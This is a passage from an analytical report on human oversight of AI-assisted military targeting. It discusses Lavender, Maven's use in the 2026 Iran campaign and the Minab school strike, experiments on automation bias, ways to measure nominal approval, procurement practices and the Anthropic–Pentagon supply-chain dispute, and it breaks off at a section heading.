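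In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF said that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. The IDF has not published figures that would let anyone test this claim, such as civilian deaths per strike with and without the tools. An expert in the same report argued that the army appeared to have lowered its standard for acceptable civilian casualties, and that this, combined with faster targeting, produced more deaths.

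Like that argument, Abraham's account attributes part of the harm to a human decision. His sources said that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a single low-ranking fighter. The IDF says that it assesses each strike individually and never by category. If Abraham's sources are right, people set that limit, and even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed it. Similarly, software such as "Where's Daddy?" can make it easy to attack someone at home, but a person has to decide that attacking homes is acceptable.

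### The 2026 campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". He said the tools could cut the time for some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

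Cooper did not name the tools in that statement. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) did, citing five unnamed people. They said that both militaries were using Maven, a platform made by the American company Palantir, and that the US version ran partly on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets during planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and AI tools also assessed strikes afterwards. That would mean AI was used in at least three of the four phases of the targeting cycle.

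Pentagon officials describe a smaller role for Maven. They stress that it does not independently select or remove targets, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report. The two descriptions are compatible if "select" means "approve", because a system can nominate and rank hundreds of buildings without approving any of them.

Anthropic forbade the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance, but neither restriction would exclude software that proposes a target for a person to approve. By March, the company's dispute with the US administration over these restrictions had reached court.

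By 11 March, the twelfth day, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day, one every three minutes. An Israeli official told the Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. The time spent on each decision can't be calculated from these rates, because much of the work was done earlier. The IDF said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. Even 9,000 hours would be only about an hour for each of the 8,900 targets in those two totals, and the lists presumably also included sites that had not yet been attacked. Neither military has said what share of the targets AI proposed, or how many proposals people rejected.

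### The school in Minab

In the first hours of the war, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while parents were on their way to collect their children. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, more than 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported higher figures, and there is no final count. No other strike of the campaign has prompted more questions about what AI contributes to target lists.

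The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images that the Post analysed with outside experts show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis of the strike, explains that the American target data still listed the building as military.

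The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy sites. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff. The volume of targets may have overwhelmed the analysts. The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to a military inquiry's preliminary findings, officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated data. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) reported the same day that sources who spoke to Reuters also pointed to old data.

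One analyst had questioned the building's classification as early as 2019, according to public reporting that Senator Kaine (2026) cited in a letter to the US defence secretary. The databases also contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Unnamed sources told Cohen (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN, July 2026) that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of those sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

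None of this shows that AI chose the school. The United States had been drawing up targets for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. The official also warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. However, planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them. On the evidence so far, the error was that people failed to correct an old record and then decided to trust it.

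AI may still have contributed indirectly by speeding up the campaign. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that, given the campaign's speed and scale, older targets may not have gone through an updated check. If Maven made it possible to attack several hundred targets a day, it also increased the number of old entries that somebody needed to re-examine. But commanders decided how fast to go, and they could have used the same software and started with a shorter target list.

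Too little use of AI may also have been part of the problem. Software can help compare a database label with recent satellite images, and the play area had been visible for about nine years. The Yeshiva World's summary of the Bloomberg report describes dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The platform can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so if an analyst accepts a warning, someone has to change the entry.

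Inquiries outside the US government have found that the strike was unlawful or probably unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty reached a similar conclusion after finding that guided weapons had directly hit the school and twelve structures in the neighbouring compound. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This is consistent with the reports of bad data, since an accurate missile will hit the wrong building if its target data is wrong. The White House rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

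The mission made the same finding about a strike on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd that killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies responsibility for the strike, and AP's account of the findings does not link it to AI.

The American inquiry could resolve much of this, but the Pentagon has not released it. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a version in April. Cohen's sources said that Central Command restricted access to what the inquiry had learned, and that by early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that it had taken longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers. President Trump has said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces could "possibly" explain the strike, but he doubts that any report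 can be conclusive.

### Maven's growth, and the contrast with Ukraine

Maven is now used for much more than finding targets. In 2024 a five-year contract was to extend it to thousands of users at five of the US military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven in October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and Poland signed a contract for the system in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

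Maven also takes in logistics data, and presumably most of these users never nominate a target. Its growth affects targeting less obviously, by replacing other systems for analysing data. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reported the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them. Israel has moved in a similar direction. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's Matzpen software unit, praised the fact that "everyone is holding the same system with the same data".

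A shared system saves time and prevents units from working with conflicting maps, but it can also remove a chance to notice a mistake. If two headquarters keep separate records and only one still lists a school as a barracks, somebody may spot the discrepancy and ask about it. That discrepancy would not appear if both headquarters read the same incorrect entry. An officer who wants the second source that the Red Cross asks for would then have to look outside the platform.

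In Ukraine, the best-known uses of AI come later in the targeting cycle and on a smaller scale. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact, so developers have added software that keeps the drone on course towards a target the pilot has marked. This software helps complete an attack that somebody has chosen, whereas Lavender and Maven help to propose whom or what to attack. Ukrainian forces also combine drone video and unit reports on shared digital maps, which is closer to what Maven does.

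Misidentification remains a risk despite the difference in purpose. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. If a pilot marks the wrong vehicle, the drone flies accurately to the wrong place. Such a mistake usually concerns one vehicle, rather than an entry that a whole military relies on for years.

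### Whether people could understand, decide and act

Human agency requires understanding, time and the power to act effectively. Whether IDF officers selecting targets in Gaza had all three depends almost entirely on whose account is right. If the IDF's procedures worked as written, an analyst examined the sources behind each suggestion, and both an intelligence officer and a commander could refuse it. They could then have had all three, if the analyst also knew how often and in what ways the software went wrong.

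If Abraham's sources are right, the officers who approved Lavender's names lacked at least the first two capacities, so their approval was nominal. They did not see why the software had chosen someone, and twenty seconds was too short to find out. An officer might know that one name in ten was wrong but could not tell which one. The published accounts give little detail about the third capacity, such as whether a name that one officer rejected could return on the next list.

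At Minab, agency varied from person to person. The analyst who reportedly raised concerns in 2019 understood the problem, but the label stayed even though there were more than six years to act on those concerns. This resembles the version of Major Lind's case in which a correct rejection changes nothing. The people who launched the missile may have seen only coordinates, and the public record does not show whether they could have questioned them.

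If CNN's sources are right, the senior commanders were in a different position. They had warnings that the data was old. They probably had time to check the target, even if they had military reasons to hurry, because it was a fixed building and their own side was choosing when to start the war. They also had the authority to take a site off the list. They therefore seem to have had all three capacities and still approved the strike. Human agency makes a careful decision possible but does not guarantee one, so a bad decision in AI-assisted targeting is not always a case of lost agency. If these commanders could have decided differently, responsibility is easier to assign to them than to an officer with twenty seconds and no evidence.

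The record is too thin to judge how carefully humans reviewed the other 5,500 or so American targets, or the targets of the Israeli strikes on Iran. Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision could be true whether they study a target for an hour or for a few seconds. An outsider would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target, what they could see besides Maven's output, and how many nominations they rejected.

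The Ukrainian pilot generally understands what the drone is about to do and can see the target. The third capacity is the weak one, because once jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot call the drone back if a civilian walks into view. The decision therefore has to be right when the pilot marks the target. There is no public record of how often this happens, or of how often the software drifts to a different object after the link fails.

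## Measuring whether human review catches the machine's errors

Armed forces rarely publish what their reviewers approved, rejected or missed, so researchers have tried to measure human review in experiments. They give people a task with a known answer, along with advice that comes from a machine or is presented as if it does. They make some of the advice wrong and count how often people follow it.

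### Too much trust and too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies, so following a machine is not in itself a sign of bias. The bias leads to *errors of commission*, in which a person acts on a wrong output, for instance by approving an ambulance office that the machine labelled a command post. It also leads to *errors of omission*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for instance by not looking for a clinic.

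The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. This can also kill civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

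Human reviewers can become worse at catching errors as the machine improves. A 2016 review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has just seen two hundred correct target nominations has little reason to examine the next one closely.

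### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, presented as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. With AI advice, people who had the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people easier to sway than none at all. These figures include switches to correct advice, so they don't show how often the AI misled people.

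Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They showed participants eight images marked as containing either enemies or civilians, each for about two-thirds of a second. They then showed one of the images again without its mark, and participants had to recall which mark it had. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

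| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, participants whom the robot contradicted did worse than chance. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real target identification. When the image reappeared, it contained no trace of the correct answer, so more time would not have helped participants check it. An officer who sees a name and a score, but none of the intelligence behind them, is in much the same position. The experiment is weaker evidence about an analyst who can examine the drone footage.

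Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the visible features of the aircraft. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when told that the AI had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way, while this made little difference to the civilians.

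Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they could not test this with their study design. The surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds it counted, but that figure is probably too high. It would mean that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The paper says it kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice per round, would produce about 524 rounds with advice, and the study counted 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in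 which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each watched twelve video clips of about twenty seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared near friendly soldiers. Some clips had labels like those of an object-recognition program, and some of the labels were false. Neither true nor false labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions, although a test of this size could have missed a moderate effect. The trainees knew the labels might be wrong, and they could see the person for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), limits the conclusion to fairly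 simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

The trainees ignored the labels but were still inaccurate. In one series of clips, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, those for the sharper footage imply that trainees made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the person carried a camera. Correct labels did not measurably improve their decisions.

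The largest test with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, which used a replica of a real AI targeting system. The sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel across two experiments, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. This gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

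It is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but much weaker evidence that they can tell a good nomination from a bad one. An officer who approved 70 per cent of the AI's nominations and 80 per cent of the human analysts' would show algorithm aversion but could still trust both too much. Giving people more detail improves review only if it helps them reject the bad nominations, and closing the gap between the two approval rates does not prove that it did.

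Results also seem to depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four negative studies tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work, and the positive studies that did the same found much weaker evidence of bias. Five of the positive studies used paid online workers, who have an incentive to finish quickly. Their results therefore apply poorly to a careful analyst, but may apply better to one whose superiors count approvals per shift.

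To learn whether people catch an AI's errors, researchers have to test them rather than ask about their trust in it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two US war colleges about what shapes their trust in AI. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers, none of the participants advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. However, people may follow a robot blindly without noticing, and neither result shows how many wrong recommendations they would catch.

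In these experiments, people deferred most when they could not check the advice and much less when the evidence was in front of them. This is a plausible reason for the difference, but the studies vary in too many other ways to prove it. How far the results apply to a busy targeting cell is uncertain. Participants decided on about a dozen cases or fewer, not several hundred in a shift, and none of the advisers was a language model that could answer their questions and objections. The experiments also tested individuals, not the orders they work under. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers responsible for them, not with an operator's bias.

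### How many errors survive review

The effect of a review depends on how many wrong nominations reach it. Suppose an area has 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 20,000 are fighters. Software flags 90 per cent of the fighters, or 18,000 people. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 980,000, or 9,800 people. The list then contains 27,800 people, 35 per cent of whom are not fighters.

The results of three possible reviewers are:

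| What the reviewer does | Names rejected | Non-fighters left | Fighters left | Share of remaining names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 9,800 | 18,000 | 35% |
| Rejects half of the wrong names and a tenth of the right ones | 24% | 4,900 | 16,200 | 23% |
| Rejects 24% of names at random | 24% | about 7,440 | about 13,660 | 35% |

The discerning reviewer takes 4,900 non-fighters off the list, which is well worth doing, but nearly one in four of the remaining 21,100 names still belongs to a non-fighter. The reviewer would have to reject about 91 per cent of the non-fighters to reduce that share to one in twenty while still removing only a tenth of the fighters.

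A second reviewer who also rejects half of the wrong names and a tenth of the right ones would reduce the share of wrong names to 14 per cent, provided the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. But if both see the same screen and the same misleading phone records, the second will probably also accept the 4,900 wrong names that the first accepted, and the share will stay close to 23 per cent.

Reviewers who check only the list cannot correct the software's omissions, which in this example were 2,000 fighters. In other cases the missing item could be a different target. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a screen on which AI highlights a single building while the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. Talbert worries that the AI determines which options the commander sees before the commander starts to weigh them. A commander who studies the highlighted building carefully will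 not learn from it that another target would endanger fewer civilians.

### How much time each nomination gets

Four reviewers who each work eight hours have 1,920 minutes between them. They can spend about 19 minutes on each nomination if there are 100 a day, but only 1 minute and 55 seconds if there are 1,000. This assumes that they take no breaks, write no reports and never have two people review the same nomination. To keep 19 minutes per nomination at the higher rate, the headquarters would need forty reviewers.

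The four reviewers could check all 27,800 names in 28 days at the faster pace or 278 days at the slower one. Whoever sets their deadline therefore also decides how closely they can check each name.

Such rates are realistic. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, citing the Washington Post, reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, although staff had prepared many of them in advance. An essay in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes a commander who must answer for AI recommendations that nobody could fully audit in the ninety seconds available. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds a hundred targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. A headquarters that made this change would need more than 180 times as many total review hours to examine each target as thoroughly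 as before.

Armies often buy these systems to save staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff. The software presumably does much of the missing staff's work at least as well, but some of those people might also have noticed mistakes.

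Reviewers do not have to spend the same time on every case. With 1,000 nominations, they could give 940 of them one minute each and still have about 16 minutes for each of the other 60. That makes sense if they can recognise the doubtful cases quickly. But if they choose the 60 with the lowest machine scores, the software's most confident mistakes will get one minute each.

### Signs of nominal approval

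Approval is nominal when the person giving it lacks the time, information or authority to reach a different decision. Inspectors can look for signs of this using four measures, though each can mislead. Review time helps show whether reviewers had long enough to decide, and their use of independent evidence helps show whether they had enough information. The rejection rate shows whether reviewers ever overrule the machine, and planted errors show whether they do so when it is wrong.

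**Review time.** An inspector can compare the time spent on a nomination with the time a proper check takes. If it takes five minutes to look up what a building is used for, a reviewer who approved the nomination after twenty seconds did not look it up. The inspector needs to see how the times are distributed, because an average can hide rushed approvals. Ninety approvals at ten seconds each and ten at three hours each average about 18 minutes. A short review can be sound if another analyst studied the site thoroughly last week and the reviewer only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Reviewers can also spend a long time on a file without checking anything useful, because they left it open while doing something else or, like Major Lind in the first version of her case, spent an hour confirming facts that could not settle the question.

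The **rejection rate** means little without a separate estimate of the share of bad nominations. If people have approved the last two thousand nominations without a single refusal, it is reasonable to ask whether they could have refused, but the nominations may simply have been good. A perfect reviewer would reject 1 per cent of nominations if 1 per cent were wrong, and 35 per cent in the example of the 27,800 names. A different team could estimate the share of bad nominations, for instance, by investigating a random sample in depth.

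A high rejection rate can be just as misleading. The random reviewer in the table rejects as many names as the discerning one but does not improve the list. A reviewer who distrusts anything labelled AI might do the same, as might a unit that has heard that inspectors like to see rejections. If rejections have no effect, the rate only measures how often reviewers object and are ignored.

**Detection of planted errors.** Testers can put false nominations into the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This is the most direct of the four measures, because it can distinguish a careful cell that receives few bad nominations from one that approves everything. Testers must plant sound nominations too, or a reviewer who rejects every case will get a perfect score. They should do this in exercises, or make sure that no planted target can reach the people who assign weapons.

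The detection rate that a test measures depends on which errors the testers plant. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that AI in US Air Force trials still proposed some bad or nonsensical options. A nonsensical attack plan is easy to reject, but the outdated entry for the school in Minab would have been much harder to catch. Reviewers will also probably be more alert if they know that half the cases are false, or that today is the test, than on an ordinary night when one case in two hundred is wrong. Small tests also leave a lot of doubt. If reviewers catch ten out of twenty planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

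Most such tests would catch only errors of commission. To test for errors of omission, testers can remove a warning the software would normally give, such as one about a nearby hospital, and see whether anyone still looks for the hospital.

**Use of independent evidence.** The record can show whether, before the approval, the reviewer consulted a source that the system had not used. A log of opened files is weak proof of this, since people can open a file without reading it or add a source afterwards to make the decision look better. A second report also adds little if its information came from the same database as the first.

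The absence of a second source is not always a failure, because the system may already have combined everything the headquarters has. The reviewer can then only examine the original material or ask for new information. Inspectors can learn more by asking how often such checks changed a decision. If they never did in several hundred cases, the nominations may have been excellent, or the reviewers may have looked only for confirmation. Planted errors can help inspectors tell which, provided the outside source contains the fact that exposes the error, as the satellite images of the play area did in Minab.

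## Keeping people able to decide, from planning to review

If a test shows that reviewers miss most of the machine's errors, the cause may date from years earlier. Perhaps planners never settled what the software was for, or the army bought a product that hides the age of its data. The AutoPractices Project therefore spread its 54 practices over nine stages of a system's life: planning before development, research and development, purchase, testing, training, political and strategic decisions, operational command, tactical use, and review or retirement. The stages overlap, and testing and training continue throughout.

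The project team chose its 49 participants for their knowledge of AI. The survey had eight open questions. Workshops followed in May and June 2025, with 21 people attending. The team then drafted the toolkit and sent it to the workshop attendees for comment before finishing it.

This method can show what experienced people consider important and turn up problems that one profession alone would miss. It can't establish that a practice works, because nobody compared a targeting cell that followed the practices with one that didn't. Respondents were asked to name activities that support human agency, so the survey was unlikely to turn up evidence that a favoured activity is useless. Armed forces already follow many of these practices for other equipment, which is some reason for confidence. Still, a military that adopts one should run a test with planted errors before and after, to see whether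 anything improves.

The toolkit also covers some parts of human agency more than others. It marks each practice with the parts it serves. By a count of those marks, 42 of the 54 practices help people understand the system, 41 help them decide in time, and only 27 help their decision take effect. A military could therefore adopt half the practices, and Major Lind's rejections of targets could still have no effect.

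### Purpose, role and level of intervention

If Lind's army has not yet bought her system, it should first ask whether it needs one. In the SIPRI report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) want buyers to ask whether a method without AI would do the same job, and whether the force could realistically use the system within its legal duties and resources. AutoPractices also wants buyers to ask whether routine use would weaken skills that staff will need when the system fails.

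If the answer is still yes, the army has to choose how narrowly to define the purpose. A broad purpose, such as "support to targeting", lets units find valuable uses that nobody foresaw, as Project Maven's operators did. A narrow one, such as "propose fixed military buildings on the rural front, and never people", gives testers something definite to test and helps Lind recognise when she has left the conditions they tested. AutoPractices favours definite limits on area, time and type of target, and recommends that planners name unsuitable uses as well as suitable ones.

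The narrow version seems better for target nomination, as long as units can ask for an extension and get an answer within days. If the answer takes a year, they will probably use the system without waiting. This failure would be visible in the records, for instance as nominations from a city when the approved use was rural. The narrow version mainly helps people understand the system, since they can hardly foresee how it will behave somewhere its planners never considered.

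Planners should then classify the software's role in the use of force by what people do with its output, whatever the product is called. The IDF calls Lavender a database, but Abraham's sources said officers treated its entries as a target list. Mistakes can also carry over into later plans. If software leaves a clinic off a map, the clinic may still be missing from a strike plan two headquarters later.

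The role helps determine how much human intervention a system needs. AutoPractices describes a spectrum on which higher risk calls for more intervention. A military might turn that into a scheme like this one:

| What the software does | Main danger | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts footage and reports | It drops something relevant | Analysts regularly search a sample of the dropped material |
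| Describes a site | Staff assume that an unmarked building is not protected | A named analyst checks for protected sites in a separate source |
| Nominates a building | A civilian building enters the target list | An analyst examines the original evidence, and a commander decides with legal advice |
| Nominates a person | A resemblance passes for proof | As for a building, plus a second analyst who starts from other evidence; or the military excludes this use |

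Matching human intervention to a system's risk supports people's capacities to decide and to act, provided that they have enough time to intervene and their refusal takes effect. A single standard for every system would be easier to teach, and nobody could argue a risky product into a lighter category. But if that standard were strict enough for systems that nominate people as targets, analysts would have to do so many checks on sorted footage that they would soon start skipping them. When systems are graded by risk, a programme office in a hurry has a reason to choose the lower grade, so somebody outside the programme should assign it. If a unit attacks on the basis of a tool that the army approved only for describing sites, that is a sign that the grade is wrong.

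### Writing the requirements into the purchase

These decisions achieve little if the product cannot support them. Goussac and Boulanin argue that a military should make its requirements "explicit, testable and contractable" before it invites bids, because adding them later is difficult. "The system shall be explainable" fails that standard, since a supplier and a buyer could disagree for years about whether it does. Lind's army could write instead:

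- For understanding: every nomination shows where its data came from, how old the data is, and whether testers have covered this kind of area.
- For deciding in time: in an exercise at the planned pace, trained reviewers catch at least 80 of 100 wrong nominations hidden among sound ones.
- For effect: a rejection removes the target from the weapons staff's list within a minute, and the target returns only with new evidence.

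The contract should also specify the number of test cases, because small tests leave the detection rate uncertain. Catching 80 of 100 errors puts the true rate between about 71 and 87 per cent, while catching 16 of 20, the same proportion, puts it between about 56 and 94 per cent.

A supplier will reasonably refuse sole responsibility for the exercise result, because the result also depends on the army's staffing and training. The contract can divide the responsibility by requiring the army to provide enough trained reviewers and the supplier to redesign the display if those reviewers still miss too much. More generally, Goussac and Boulanin point out that the contract determines what the supplier must prove and who is accountable for which failures. It can also require the supplier to hand over the documents that legal reviewers need.

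Somebody then has to check the supplier's claims, and this step has failed if the only evidence of accuracy in the file came from the supplier. A military can keep its own experts, who know its missions and can work with secret data, or pay outside evaluators, who may be easier to find than specialists willing to work for a government salary. Britain has started a shared platform, the AI Model Arena, which measures models against the defence ministry's benchmarks. AutoPractices warns against relying solely on existing test results, even an ally's.

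Buyers must also choose between a finished product and a service that the supplier keeps updating, usually through a cloud platform. Goussac and Boulanin report from Ukraine that an enemy's countermeasures can cancel an AI advantage within months, which is a strong argument for continuous updates. But the software Lind uses in May could then differ from the version testers examined in March. A contract can require the supplier to announce each change and let the army postpone it.

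Ukraine has also moved some buying decisions to combat units, which choose directly from more than 1,000 products on an online market called Brave1. The units know what they need but are poorly placed to test sellers' claims. Products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of the review are public.

Dependence on a supplier can also weaken human agency. Even if an officer has the authority to reject a system's advice, an army that cannot work without the system is much less able to stop using it. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, a policy brief that followed the UN's June 2026 talks in Geneva, Arguello warns that states can import such dependence when they buy military AI. AutoPractices recommends keeping several suppliers where resources allow.

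### Limits that suppliers set

Suppliers can also set limits by forbidding certain uses of their products. In 2026, such restrictions led to a court case between the US defence department and Anthropic.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, describes the dispute that followed. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this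 language, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon mainly argued that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations, according to Eastman (2026) in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*. Anthropic argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority.

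Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal designations, and the courts reached different results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another provider (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

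Both rulings concern what a government may do to a supplier, not whether supplier limits are a good way to keep people in charge of targeting. In favour of such limits, a supplier knows its model's weaknesses, and its terms stay in place when a minister changes the policy. "Any lawful use" is also a broad standard. It excludes unlawful attacks but gives little guidance on whether a reviewer should get twenty seconds or twenty minutes.

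On the other hand, a company answers to its owners and customers, not to the voters or soldiers who bear the consequences. It may not be able to see how a military uses its product on secret networks, so it can't easily enforce its terms. A commander also has reason to worry that a tool's seller might object in the middle of an operation. And a military that dislikes one company's limits can buy from another, unless the whole industry sets the same limits.

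Although suppliers sometimes restrict use, Goussac and Boulanin describe companies lobbying for faster adoption and warn that close collaboration can let industry shape military requirements. Anthropic's two limits also do not cover target nomination. Supplier limits can be a useful backstop, but a government that wants boundaries on target nomination has to write them itself, in rules that still apply after it changes supplier. A planning file whose only list of forbidden uses comes from the supplier's terms is a sign that it hasn't done so.

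### Testing people and software together

Engineers can test the software on its own thousands of times and repeat the tests after every change. Trials with people are slow and produce far fewer cases, but only they can show whether Lind notices the ambulance office. AutoPractices recommends that testers examine how well users understand and interact with the system, as well as whether it works technically.

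A good trial compares analysts working alone, the software alone, and analysts using the software. Suppose that analysts alone misclassify 12 buildings in 100, and that the software misclassifies 8 with or without them. The army may want analysts to use the software, since they make fewer errors with it. But the analysts add nothing to the software's accuracy, so it would be misleading to describe their review as a safeguard. If analysts using the software misclassified only 5, their review would be reducing errors.

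Test conditions matter as much as numbers. Trials should run at the planned pace and include some night shifts and unfamiliar terrain. AutoPractices also recommends involving lawyers, ethicists and operators and using precise measures, because staff under pressure to deliver may just tick off a checklist. The trials can support all three parts of human agency if they record what reviewers understood, how long they needed, and what happened after they refused. Someone must also have the authority to decide, based on the trials, not to field the system. If every product passes, that authority may be missing, though the products may also be very good.

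### What the screen shows

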